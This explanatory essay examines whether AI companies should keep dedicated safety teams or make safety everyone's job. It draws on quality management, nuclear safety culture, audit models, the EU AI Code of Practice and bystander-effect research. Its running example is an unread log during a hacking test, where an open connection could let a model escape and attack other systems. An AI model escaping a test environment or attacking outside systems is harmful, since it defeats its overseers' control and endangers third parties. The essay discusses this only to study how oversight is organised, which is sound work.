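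Lean Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) gives its author's impression that Deming would have mocked the saying "quality is everyone's responsibility". On this reading, everybody should be involved in quality, but not everybody is equally responsible, because factory-floor staff don't design the system they work in. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) made a milder point: quality may be everybody's job, but nobody can take part effectively without rules for action, which he wanted managers to base on statistics. An AI company that dissolved its safety team and gave its engineers no such rules would be making safety everybody's job without giving them what Deming thought they needed to do it.

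Critics of AI companies could even quote Deming, who says in another of the Goodreads excerpts that "Divided responsibility means that nobody is responsible." Baudin (2012) explains that Deming distrusted inspection partly because responsibility becomes diluted when several inspectors check the same product. Responsibility can be diluted in the same way between a builder and a safety team.

Baudin also sees a limit to Deming's argument, which did not distinguish inspection by people from testing by machines. Manufacturers of computer chips test them automatically at the end of production, and get consistent results if they calibrate the equipment properly. Like chips, AI models need testing after they are made. Developers can build in some safety by filtering the training data, but they can't predict everything a model will be able to do. Baudin adds that the value of automatic tests depends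 on the people who program them. At an AI company those people need to know what an attacker might try, and the engineers who built the model may not know this.

### Security as part of a developer's job

Programmers have their own version of Dodge's line, "You can't test quality into a product." The DevelopSense article says people in the software business have been repeating it for at least 35 years, and many security engineers reason the same way. Companies used to have specialists attack a program shortly before its release to find its weaknesses. If the specialists discovered that the design let one customer read another's files, the developers had to rebuild part of a finished product or release it with the flaw. Many companies now ask developers to think about attackers while designing a feature and to scan their own code as they write it. Security engineers call this "shifting left"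 because schedules show the early stages of a project on the left.

*Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, gives a practical reason for spreading safety work across teams. Even smaller firms have only about one to one and a half security staff for every hundred employees, and people outside the security team make thousands of decisions that affect security. At that ratio, specialists cannot look at most of what their colleagues do. Their knowledge is also limited, so a team that is excellent at protecting networks and passwords may not be able to tell whether a model for sorting hospital patients disadvantages some of them.

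The essay is mainly about hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI, and it argues against the belief that AI developers can finish the safety work before anyone uses their models. But its reasoning also applies inside an AI company. A safety team can certify a model in a test environment and still know little about what a product team will connect it to.

The security precedent is a weaker argument for abolishing a safety team. The same essay says that serious businesses employ a chief information security officer, and often have other teams and named individuals responsible for particular risks. Its author wants every organisation that adopts AI to have people with direct responsibility for AI safety. Developers who scan their own code also need somebody to choose the scanner, update its list of known weaknesses and investigate break-ins. Security specialists generally do this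 work, so a company still needs them after it makes developers responsible for secure code, though their job changes.

### How AI company leaders use the argument

Mark Chen argued that OpenAI should merge its safety and research teams because separate teams get involved late. According to TNW, he did not want safety to be a final checkpoint before launch. He did not say that specialists were unnecessary.

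Elon Musk made a much more radical claim in 2026 about xAI, his AI company. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports former employees telling The Verge that xAI had "zero safety whatsoever". According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, when the blogger thezvi shared some of these remarks, Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI, not that of "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla made the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket, both without a safety team.

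Musk is right that a department can be a sham, and thezvi wondered whether Musk was admitting that xAI's former safety department had been one. If it had no power, Musk was the person best placed to give it some. At some point xAI also advertised for a *Manager, Safety Operations* in Texas. The advertisement is closed and undated, so it may be older than Musk's statement, and its warning about violent threats and pornography suggests that the job was about harmful content.

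### Do Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team?

American law makes Musk's claim about SpaceX hard to accept. A company that launches rockets under a federal licence must maintain a "safety organization", according to eCFR's *System safety program* (text as of August 2026). For each launch, the company must designate a mission director, who gives final approval, and a safety official, who has direct access to the mission director. The safety official may examine all of the company's ground and flight safety operations and independently monitors whether staff follow the rules. The mission director must ensure that all of the official's concerns are addressed. Licence applicants must describe this organisation to the regulator.

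The regulation applies to SpaceX's licensed launches, though it does not name the company. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already required launch companies to have an employee who monitored safety independently. A company could meet these rules with a small staff that it does not call a team, but telling everyone to be careful would not be enough, because the rules require one person to check other people's work and another to give final approval. Thezvi also says that SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team, though he cites no documents.

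Outsiders also look at SpaceX's rockets. Before the company flew astronauts, it proposed fueling its rockets with them on board. Fortune (2016) reported that a committee advising NASA objected, and that its chairman, the former astronaut Thomas Stafford, called this "a hazardous operation". The explosion of an unmanned SpaceX rocket had increased the committee's concern. When a SpaceX Starship later exploded in flight, the Federal Aviation Administration opened an investigation and the company promised to cooperate, according to ProPublica. Musk called the explosion "barely a bump in the road". So when he says that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule, he is citing the confidence of a customer that has its own experts and takes outside advice.

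There is less evidence about Tesla. Thezvi says it has an Environmental, Health and Safety team. If so, Musk's statement is literally false, but teams with that name usually protect factory workers and handle pollution rules, and the engineers who make cars safe in a crash may work elsewhere. American carmakers must also meet federal safety standards, and a federal regulator can order a recall. On whether Tesla makes the safest car, thezvi reports that three AI chatbots, including Musk's own Grok, chose Mazda and a fourth chose Volvo, but chatbots' answers are poor evidence about car safety.

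An excellent rocket doesn't show that a company is careful about other dangers. According to Jatan's *A worrisome report on safety issues at SpaceX*, a Reuters investigation of the company's industrial sites found at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries. In one case, a part broke off during an engine test and struck a worker. Two employees told Reuters that the company had found a flaw in the part before the test but had not fixed it, according to *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars*. Other sources said senior managers had received repeated warnings about rushing the engine. SpaceX did not respond to Reuters' questions. If these accounts are right, the people closest to the engine knew first that it was dangerous, as defenders of embedded safety would predict, but they still needed someone with the authority to postpone the test.

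Tesla and SpaceX are poor models for an AI company without safety staff, because the law requires SpaceX to have a safety organisation and regulators can investigate the products both companies sell.

### Insufficient or unnecessary?

A safety team can do harm if it makes other staff less careful, but the size of the harm depends on how careful they were before. Suppose that without a safety team, each of the eight teams has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the open connection in time. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Now suppose the company adds a safety team, and the other teams relax so much that each has only a one-in-fifty chance. If the safety team would catch the mistake 80% of the time, the chance that someone catches it rises to about 83%. If the safety team checks late and catches only 30% of such mistakes, that chance falls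 to about 40%, and the company would have been safer without it.

In this invented example, the safety team makes the company safer if it catches more than about half of the mistakes, so the defenders could be right about a weak team and wrong about a good one. Their argument also assumes that the eight teams were looking for mistakes to begin with. If nobody was assigned to read the log and each team had almost no chance of noticing a mistake, almost any safety team would be an improvement. Evidence about how much engineers really relax could come from sources such as interview studies of software developers.

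The other complaints are about teams that a company has set up badly. If the safety team arrives late, the company can involve it when a project starts, as Chen said he wanted. If the team has no power, the chief executive can let it delay a release. Closing the team would end any false reassurance to outsiders, but it wouldn't give anyone else the power the team lacked. Thezvi agrees with Musk that safety should be everyone's job but says that this "doesn't get you out of having a dedicated team". He points out that security, recruiting and controlling costs are also everyone's job and still need dedicated teams.

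The claim that builders know first is also only partly true. The infrastructure, network and evaluation teams each know more than a safety team about one part of the danger, but making all three responsible for safety doesn't mean that any of them will put the parts together.

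## The third view: a duty on everyone and named owners for decisions

People who hold the third view think the other two sides are arguing over a false choice, because a company can have both widespread care and clear ownership. It could give one person the job of putting the parts together and still expect all eight teams to look out for danger. Feigenbaum recommended combining the two in factories, and the nuclear power industry has worked out how to do so in unusual detail.

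On this view, the four things the slogan treats as one go to different people. Everyone has the duty to work carefully and report danger, including the finance analyst who happens to see a strange address in the log. Named people have the other three. One network engineer has the task of reading the log each morning, and a colleague covers his days off. Whichever of them is on duty can halt a test immediately, but only the head of evaluations can restart it. She also answers for the test as a whole, so an investigator would begin by asking her how she made sure that somebody read the log.

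Naming these people doesn't settle whether they should report to the head of research or to a safety chief outside it.

### What the nuclear industry wrote down

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. Power Magazine quotes the group's "vital conclusion" that one senior member of a plant's operational staff should have complete authority and responsibility for its safety. The group wanted a safety culture to supplement formal procedures, so its approach combined a shared attitude with a named owner from the beginning.

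The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) includes in safety culture the "personal dedication and accountability of all individuals" whose work affects a plant's safety. But managers must also write down each person's responsibilities in enough detail to prevent ambiguity. They then review the descriptions together to make sure there are "no omissions or overlaps and no problems of shared responsibilities", and someone more senior approves the result. Staff should know their immediate colleagues' responsibilities as well as their own.

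At the AI company, that review would mean comparing the job descriptions of all eight teams and looking for work that appears in none of them. A manager who did this before the hacking test would have had a good chance of noticing that nobody's job included reading the log.

The advisory group expected organisations to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added questions they could use to examine themselves. Can staff cite the documents that define their responsibilities? Is there a senior manager whose main responsibility is nuclear safety, and how does his standing compare with that of other department heads? The second question would be useful to ask an AI company that has just reorganised.

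The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) give whoever holds the licence to run a nuclear facility the prime responsibility for its safety, which they cannot delegate. Designers and contractors also have responsibilities, and governments must set up an independent regulator, but neither reduces the licence holder's responsibility. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that an outside laboratory had tested the model.

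The American nuclear industry has its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The first principle in INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) is "Everyone is personally responsible for nuclear safety." The text below it begins, "Responsibility and authority for nuclear safety are well defined and clearly understood." INPO wants every position, from the board of directors down, to have a written role and authority and enough staff and money to match, and it wants one point of accountability for each important safety decision. Plant operators also have the authority to put the plant in a safe condition when they face something unexpected, and they know that their managers expect them to use it.

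INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) combines a duty on everyone with named owners for decisions. It also calls for a way to raise concerns that is independent of line managers' influence. Staff must establish that an action is safe before they proceed, but they do not have to prove it unsafe in order to stop.

### Borrowing only the first half

People can easily repeat the first principle and leave out the text below it. Even the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, does so in a summary of its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, where the whole entry for personal accountability is "All individuals take personal responsibility for safety." The omission does little harm at a nuclear plant, which still has a licence, written roles and inspectors.

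An AI company that adopted only that sentence might have none of these. An engineer who noticed the open connection would feel obliged to act, but could get as stuck as the one whose ticket sat in a queue that no team owned. If the company had also dissolved its safety team, it would have lost an independent unit that examines safety practices and reports to senior management, which the IAEA's advisers thought large organisations needed.

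However, the nuclear texts support critics of AI companies less than those critics might hope. INPO treats the chain of command that starts with the chief executive as "the only source of direction". Oversight groups and outside advisers supply information, but the company must not let them weaken the authority of line managers. On this model, a safety team can investigate anything and tell the chief executive what it finds, but it can't veto a launch. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives its Safety Advisory Group a similar role.

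Reactors also differ from AI models. Reactor operators know roughly what a safe condition is, which is that the nuclear reaction has stopped and the core is being kept cool. An AI company can do something comparable by halting a test, but if it has published a model for anyone to download, it can't switch off the downloaded copies. Nuclear operators also need a licence before they start. The nuclear texts are advice that experts drew up after studying accidents, and they don't include measurements of whether plants with better-defined roles have fewer accidents.

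### Independent and involved

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies accidents, had advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Congressional staff checking NASA's reforms asked him how to design a safety organisation. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) recalls that the question caught him "completely off guard".

He began by asking why the job is so hard, and called the problem "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water on a project when they raise doubts that stop its progress. The gun is empty because they have little to offer when the project's managers ask how to resolve those doubts without missing their deadline. Managers learn to avoid safety staff. After an accident, safety staff regain some influence, but as memories fade, the pressure to produce takes over again.

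Woods concluded that a safety organisation must meet four requirements:

- **Independent:** it challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk. To make this possible, it gets its money directly and not through headquarters, and its leaders are accountable to someone outside the normal chain of command.
- **Involved:** it takes part in everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting exceptions to them and judging whether a system is ready.
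- **Informed:** it finds out for itself how people actually do the work, which may differ from how managers imagine it.
- **Informative:** it uses that knowledge to show the organisation where it is weak and where to spend money.

Woods says that these requirements conflict, and the conflict between the first two is the most relevant to AI companies. If the company puts a safety reviewer on the team that builds test environments, she hears about Thursday's rebuild the same day. But she also helped plan it, so objecting would mean criticising her own work, and she wants her colleagues to meet their deadline. If the company puts her in a separate department with its own budget, she can object freely but may not learn of the rebuild for weeks. Woods warns that managers who see safety staff as a threat tend to keep them away from real decisions and busy with irrelevant statistics.

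His remedy is to give the safety organisation a substantial budget and let it decide how to spend it on helping other teams. The reviewer could then pay for the software that checks for an open connection before each test. Her colleagues would have a reason to tell her about rebuilds, because she could help them as well as turn down their requests.

By this standard, OpenAI's July 2026 merger may have made the safety teams more involved but less independent, because their leader answers to an executive who also runs research, an arrangement Woods would reject.

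Microsoft has tried to combine a duty on everyone with named owners in computer security. After Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email accounts in 2023 and a federal review board criticised the company's security culture, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in 2024 to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review, so managers ask about it. It also put deputy chief information security officers in its engineering divisions, where they oversee security work with the company's chief information security officer, and tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals. The deputies are meant to be involved in a division's work while keeping a link to someone outside it. Much of the public evidence about the results comes from Microsoft's own progress reports, so it is hard to say how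 well this has worked.

Woods also raises a problem with having a single owner for everything. He compares an organisation's margin of safety to a fishery, which every boat owner has a reason to overuse. Each of the eight teams likewise has a reason to leave the log unread. The usual remedy is to put one authority in charge of the whole fishery, but Woods cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that command from above often works badly and that several authorities with overlapping powers can manage a shared resource well. The IAEA's advisers, by contrast, wanted no overlaps.

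The two ideas are compatible if responsibilities for checking overlap. One engineer can own the log while two other people, with different bosses, have reason to ask whether he read it. But Woods offers the fishery only as an analogy and doesn't name an organisation that has met all four of his requirements.

### The three lines model

Many large companies already arrange their checks this way, using the "three lines of defense" model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The teams that make and sell the product own the risks it creates. A risk function gives them expert help and also monitors and challenges them. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. The risk function is part of management, so only the auditors are independent of the executives.

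In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, worked out how AI companies could use the model. He reports that it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it, though the survey left out people who had never heard of it. When he wrote, neither the big technology companies nor research laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind appeared to have adopted it.

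In Schuett's version, ownership begins with the person closest to the work who has some authority over it. That is the senior researcher leading a project at a research laboratory, or the manager in charge of an AI product at a big technology company. Above them are managers of wider areas, and at the top is the executive responsible for research or product development, such as the chief scientific officer. These people have to find the risks, estimate how serious they are, reduce them and tell the board how much risk is left. Schuett also wants a chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so the board does not depend entirely on what research managers choose to tell it.

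Under this view, the lead researcher on the hacking test would own the risk of an escape. She could give the log to the network engineer, but she would still have to explain to her manager how she knew the environment was sealed. The risk function would ask all the teams what they knew about the test, which would give it a chance to connect the rebuild with the strange traffic. Auditors would later check whether any of this had happened.

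Schuett argues that the model could expose gaps in a company's coverage of its risks and help the board oversee managers, but he found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces harm. The closest research covers only internal audit. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey was small and measured only perceptions. A study of large Danish companies found that those that more closely followed the model's practices for business teams and risk functions performed better financially, but financial performance is not a measure of safety.

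Critics in banking complain, among other things, that several layers of control can leave nobody really in charge. Schuett takes such criticisms seriously but doesn't think they discredit the model as a whole. He expects the results to depend mostly on how a company implements the model. He also warns that even good evidence from other industries might not apply to AI companies, which do more research and create a wider range of risks.

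The three lines model is also limited because the institute designed it to help an organisation achieve its own objectives. If a board has decided to release AI models as fast as its competitors do, the three lines may accurately tell the board how much danger it is accepting, and the board can accept it anyway.

### The European Union's version

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with making biological weapons. One way to comply is to follow the Safety and Security Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers had a year before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, in August 2026.

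Under the chapter's commitment on responsibility, companies promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy attitude to risk. This last promise is the general duty. The promise to define responsibilities covers four roles, which closely resemble the three lines model with a board on top.

*Ownership* goes to the executives whose business creates the risk. At the company with the unread log, the head of research would own the risk of an escape during the hacking test and pass part of it to the head of evaluations, who would assign the log to the network engineer. The head of product would own the dangers of selling the model. Neither could say that safety was another department's job.

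*Support and monitoring* goes to an executive outside research and product development, such as a chief risk officer. Her staff would help the evaluation team plan the test and would check that somebody was reading the log. Since they would deal with all the teams, they would also be well placed to combine what the infrastructure, network and evaluation teams each know.

*Assurance* means independently checking whether the company's precautions are adequate and telling the board the result. The head of internal audit might do this with help from outside auditors, for example by picking ten past tests at random and looking for evidence that an engineer had read the log each morning.

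*Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body. Its members would read the auditor's findings, not the log itself, and ask the head of research why, for example, nobody had read the log in four of the ten tests.

The finance and data teams have none of these roles, but they would still have to report a strange address if they saw one. The roles also do not give the engineer who finds the connection on Saturday the power to halt the test. The company would have to give him that power separately, as nuclear operators do for their control room staff.

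Most of the leading Western developers signed in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, in which it promised to define who was responsible for its most serious risks. Musk later dismissed safety departments as fake. xAI could keep its promise without a safety department, but it would still have to define who was responsible, not just say that safety was everyone's job.

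Signatories have to describe these arrangements in their safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for an imaginary developer, has separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. OpenAI's equivalent is its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

OpenAI's public account of its structure fits some of the four roles better than others. A board committee that can review the chief executive's decisions looks like oversight, and executives who run research can own its risks. The monitoring role is harder to place. After the July 2026 merger, the head of safety systems reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Making either of them the monitor would depart from the arrangement the Code describes, in which the monitoring executive has no responsibility for research.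 OpenAI may have given the role to somebody else, and the Code gives companies some freedom to adapt the roles to their own structure. A regulator who wanted to know whether the safety teams had lost their independence in the merger could start by asking OpenAI who its monitor is.

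## Do people at work hold back when others could act?

Both sides in the dispute assume that people do less when somebody else could act. Critics expect each of the eight teams to leave the log to the other seven, and defenders expect all eight to relax once the company has a safety team. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1960s, mostly on strangers in emergencies, and economists have a mathematical model of it. There is less research on people at work. In one large workplace experiment, people volunteered about as often in a team of 300 as in a team of three.

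### The seizure on the intercom

In 1964 the New York Times reported that at least 38 people had watched from their apartments while a man murdered Kitty Genovese, and that none had tried to help. Commentators blamed moral decay and the alienation of city life, but the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected that the number of witnesses had contributed. Each witness could see other people at lit windows but could not tell what they were doing, so each might have felt less pressure to act, expected less of the blame, or assumed that someone had already called the police. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues note in *Would I be Helped?* that later researchers have questioned the newspaper's account, but the experiment that the account prompted does not depend on its accuracy.

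Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 of them women. They put each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he stammered, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask what anyone else was doing. The experimenter had also said he would not be listening, so that students would not see him as the person responsible.

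The researchers then timed how long the student took to leave the room and fetch help. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. Every student who thought they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the largest group ever did. No student who had waited three minutes went for help after that.

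The samples were small, with only 13 students in the largest group condition, so the 31% is four people and a repeat could easily give a different figure. The overall pattern is unlikely to be chance, though, and many later experiments found it too.

The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned about the victim. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided, torn between the guilt of not helping and the fear of making fools of themselves by overreacting. Personality tests, including one for social responsibility, did not predict who would help. Students who believed others were listening said this had not affected what they did, but the results show that it had. An AI company therefore couldn't find out just by asking its engineers whether they were leaving the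 log to one another.

In one variation, the students thought the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. If people hold back because they expect someone better qualified to act, as in The Decision Lab's account of diffusion of responsibility, these students should have held back more than usual. All five went for help. But five people are too few to settle the matter, and fetching an experimenter takes no medical skill. A finance analyst who has to judge whether network traffic is dangerous has a better excuse for leaving it to an expert.

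### Less help from each person, but not less help overall

The victim cares more about whether anybody helps than about what each listener does. Darley and Latané estimated the chance that at least one person in a real group would help as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where n is the number of listeners and P is each one's chance of helping. The earlier example of eight teams noticing an open connection used the same formula.

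A lone listener had an 85% chance of having gone for help by the time the victim's voice cut out. With two listeners, each had a 62% chance, so the chance that at least one went for help was 1 − 0.38², or about 86%. With five listeners, each had a 31% chance, which gives 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. The victim's chance of getting help was therefore almost the same in all three cases, because the extra listeners made up for each one's lower chance of responding.

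The larger group was slower, however. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped the victim about half the time, while a group of five never had. The difference largely disappeared after the first minute. A minute's hesitation would hardly matter for the unread log, since the connection may be open for weeks. But people at work can hesitate for days, and a model already attacking another company's systems may do most of its damage in that time.

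By the same formula, eight people who each act about 21% of the time are together as reliable as one person who acts 85% of the time. So even if critics are right that each team cares less, they can be wrong that nobody will act. But the formula only works if the eight people fail independently. If all eight teams believe that the security team approved the connection, they will all keep quiet, and adding a ninth team with the same belief would not help.

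The formula also shows when a second checker is worth having. Suppose one engineer catches 90% of open connections when she checks alone. If a colleague also checks, and both know it, each may become less careful. If their mistakes are independent, the pair still catches more than she did alone as long as each catches more than about 68%. At 68%, each misses about 32% of connections, so both miss the same connection about 10% of the time (0.32 × 0.32), the same as her miss rate alone. In the intercom experiment, the fall from 85% to 62% when a second listener was present almost exactly cancelled the benefit of having two.

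### Danger and street fights

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Many of the earlier studies had found that people are less likely to help when others are present. Philpot and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as finding that this effect is small to medium in size and weaker when people think the situation is dangerous.

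In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man start to become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone presented as another participant. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%, so having company made almost no difference when the woman was clearly in serious trouble.

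If people at work behave the same way, they will hold back most when a warning looks minor or ambiguous. Many warnings at an AI company do, such as a strange address in a log. Even in the intercom experiment, where the victim was choking, 26 of the 65 students who answered a questionnaire said they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 had wondered whether it was a fake. An engineer who finds the connection on Saturday has less evidence that something is wrong than those students had.

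Philpot and colleagues collected 219 surveillance videos of public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, and counted the bystanders who tried to calm things down, for example by blocking or pulling away an aggressor or by comforting a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Although most bystanders did not intervene, at least one did in 90.9% of the conflicts.

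Help was also more likely when more people were there. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6. The rate of intervention did not differ detectably among the three cities, although people feel much less safe in central Cape Town.

The study may make bystanders look more helpful than they generally are, because the cameras covered city centres with many bars and the researchers counted even a calming gesture as an intervention. Earlier studies found much less help. One based on official assault records found that bystanders had tried to mediate in only 10.8% of incidents, though Philpot and colleagues think records and on-the-spot observers miss a lot of what happens in a fight. The researchers also did not control how many people were present, so the videos cannot show whether each person would have been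 more likely to step in if alone.

Somebody responded in most of the study's videos, which undermines the idea that a crowd usually does nothing. It also weakens the suggestion that a problem visible to five teams will probably get no response, which tianpan.co makes by opening its discussion of neglected AI products with the story of Genovese's 38 silent witnesses. But everyone near a street fight can see it, while the teams in the log example have to open a file to learn that anything is wrong.

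### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also hold back because it is the sensible thing to do. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which each member of a group benefits if at least one of them does a job, but whoever does it bears the burden alone. Each member wants the job done but would prefer someone else to do it. Diekmann linked the game's result to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described.

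To apply the game to the log, suppose each team saves b hours if anyone reads it, and reading it takes c hours. In the earlier example b was smaller than c, so no team read the log. In the volunteer's dilemma b is larger than c. Suppose reading the log still takes an hour, but each team loses ten hours on average if no one reads it. Then any team would read the log if it expected the others not to.

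There are N teams, which decide at the same time without talking to one another. Let q be the probability that a given team does not read the log. A team that reads it gets b − c for certain. A team that doesn't read it gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 teams does, which has probability 1 − qᴺ⁻¹. If reading were the better choice, every team would read, and then any one of them could save an hour by not bothering. If not reading were better, nobody would read, and then any one of them would gain by doing so. The teams can therefore only settle into a stable pattern in which all behave alike if both choices are equally good:

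b − c = b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹)

This simplifies to qᴺ⁻¹ = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that none of the N teams reads the log is q multiplied by itself N times:

P(nobody reads it) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

A team on its own has no one to wait for, so it reads the log every time. With c/b = 0.1, the results for larger numbers are:

| Teams that could read the log | Chance that a given team reads it | Chance that nobody reads it |
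|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 28% | 7.2% |
| 30 | 8% | 9.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.9% |

The chance that nobody reads the log rises with each added team and approaches c/b, or 10%. In this model, unlike in the surveillance videos, more potential helpers make help less likely. Extra teams don't make the others better off either. Each team does equally well by reading or not reading, so its average gain is still b − c, or nine hours, the same as if it read the log every day itself.

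This argument for the critics depends on comparing the eight teams with an owner who never fails. Suppose instead that the company assigns the log to one engineer, the other teams stop looking, and she overlooks the open connection one time in ten. The danger then goes unnoticed 10% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the eight teams without an owner. The owner does better only if she misses fewer than about one connection in 14.

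This comparison may favor the eight teams, because it assumes that they never overlook anything once they open the log. If each team also misses one connection in ten, reading the log is only 90% as useful, so c/b in the formula becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The chance that nobody notices the connection rises to 8.1%, still below the single owner's 10%. The eight teams do slightly better because sometimes more than one of them reads the log, and one can catch what another misses.

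If readers never miss a connection, the eight teams together spend an average of about 2.2 hours a day reading a log that one team could read in an hour. Adding the expected loss of 5.8 hours brings the daily total to about eight hours. With an owner who misses one connection in ten, the total is nine hours, one of reading and eight of expected loss. If she misses only one in 20, the total falls to five. In this example, the company should prefer an owner only if she is fairly reliable.

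Appointing her solves a problem that the teams can't easily solve themselves. Diekmann (1993) points out that the game has N other stable outcomes, in each of which one person does the job and the rest do not. Once everyone knows who that person is, nobody gains by behaving differently. But without coordination, a group usually can't settle who it will be. A manager can settle it by naming an owner.

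The model's predictions about real groups have had mixed success. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found in a laboratory version that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But the prediction that larger groups fail more often depends on the model's assumptions. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, instead assumes that people dislike not knowing the odds of what others will do. In her version, small groups may still do worse as they grow, but a large enough group always gets a volunteer, because some members always volunteer while others never do. Many workplaces seem to contain both kinds of people, and a company that relies on its volunteers to read the log may not know who they are until one of them leaves.

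### Volunteering in a team of 300

Managers often assign work by asking for volunteers, especially in software development, where many teams decide among themselves who does what. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) tested this practice with more than 2,000 people on a German website that offers small paid jobs.

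The researchers posed as an ordinary employer. They paid each worker €0.90 to rate 30 comments from an online forum and mark any that contained hate speech. Then they told the workers that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anyone volunteered, every member would get another €0.90, and if nobody did, nobody would get it. Teams had three, 30 or 300 members. Workers could not talk to their teammates or see their choices.

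Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered in all three cases, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance. With the costs in the table above, the model would have predicted a fall from 68% to 1%. The workers' real costs were different, but the model predicts a steep fall for almost any cost. About 93% of workers correctly recalled the size of their team afterwards, so they had understood the arrangement. In extra versions of the experiment, people working alone volunteered more often when their own choice decided whether they got the bonus, and less often when there was no extra pay. So they found the work costly and responded to money.

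At these rates, a team of three gets no volunteer about one time in ten. A team of 30 almost always gets at least one, but a team of 300 gets more than 150 people doing a job that needs one. The company would be unlikely to miss a danger this way, but it would waste a lot of work.

Workers who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, although the model predicts they would be less likely to. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to volunteer don't want to look selfish to their employer or to themselves. This would support the case for embedded safety work, whose defenders hope that careful colleagues make each other more careful. But people's own willingness to volunteer could instead shape what they expect, since willing people may assume that others are like them.

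The purpose of the task seems to have mattered too. The workers' ratings contributed to research on hate speech. In a further experiment, the researchers told workers that volunteering had no importance apart from the money, and this time team size did affect how many volunteered. Engineers who believe that their checks protect people may therefore be less inclined to leave those checks to others. That belief might be harder to sustain if daily checks find no problems for a year.

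People at an AI company may be somewhat less willing to volunteer. About a third of the people who opened the job had dropped out before the researchers asked for volunteers, so those who remained may have been more willing than average. The task they were asked to volunteer for was short and similar to one they had just done. Most importantly, the researchers asked each worker directly and explained what would happen if nobody volunteered, whereas no manager has asked the eight teams to read the log. A manager who wants to use this result should at least ask people to do the work and tell them what depends on it.

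### Open secrets

Reading a log is different from telling a manager about a problem already found, which Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) studied in *The voice bystander effect*. They surveyed employees and managers in teams at a large American company, then ran a laboratory experiment with students and a study in which American workers responded to a described situation.

*The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from Maryland Smith, the University of Maryland's business school, describes three studies, of 132 employees at an electronics company, 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three, people who thought that many colleagues knew about a problem were less willing to raise it with management. This remained true after the researchers accounted for whether people thought it was safe to speak up and whether they expected it to make a difference. People seemed to feel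 that others knew just as much and could just as well report it.

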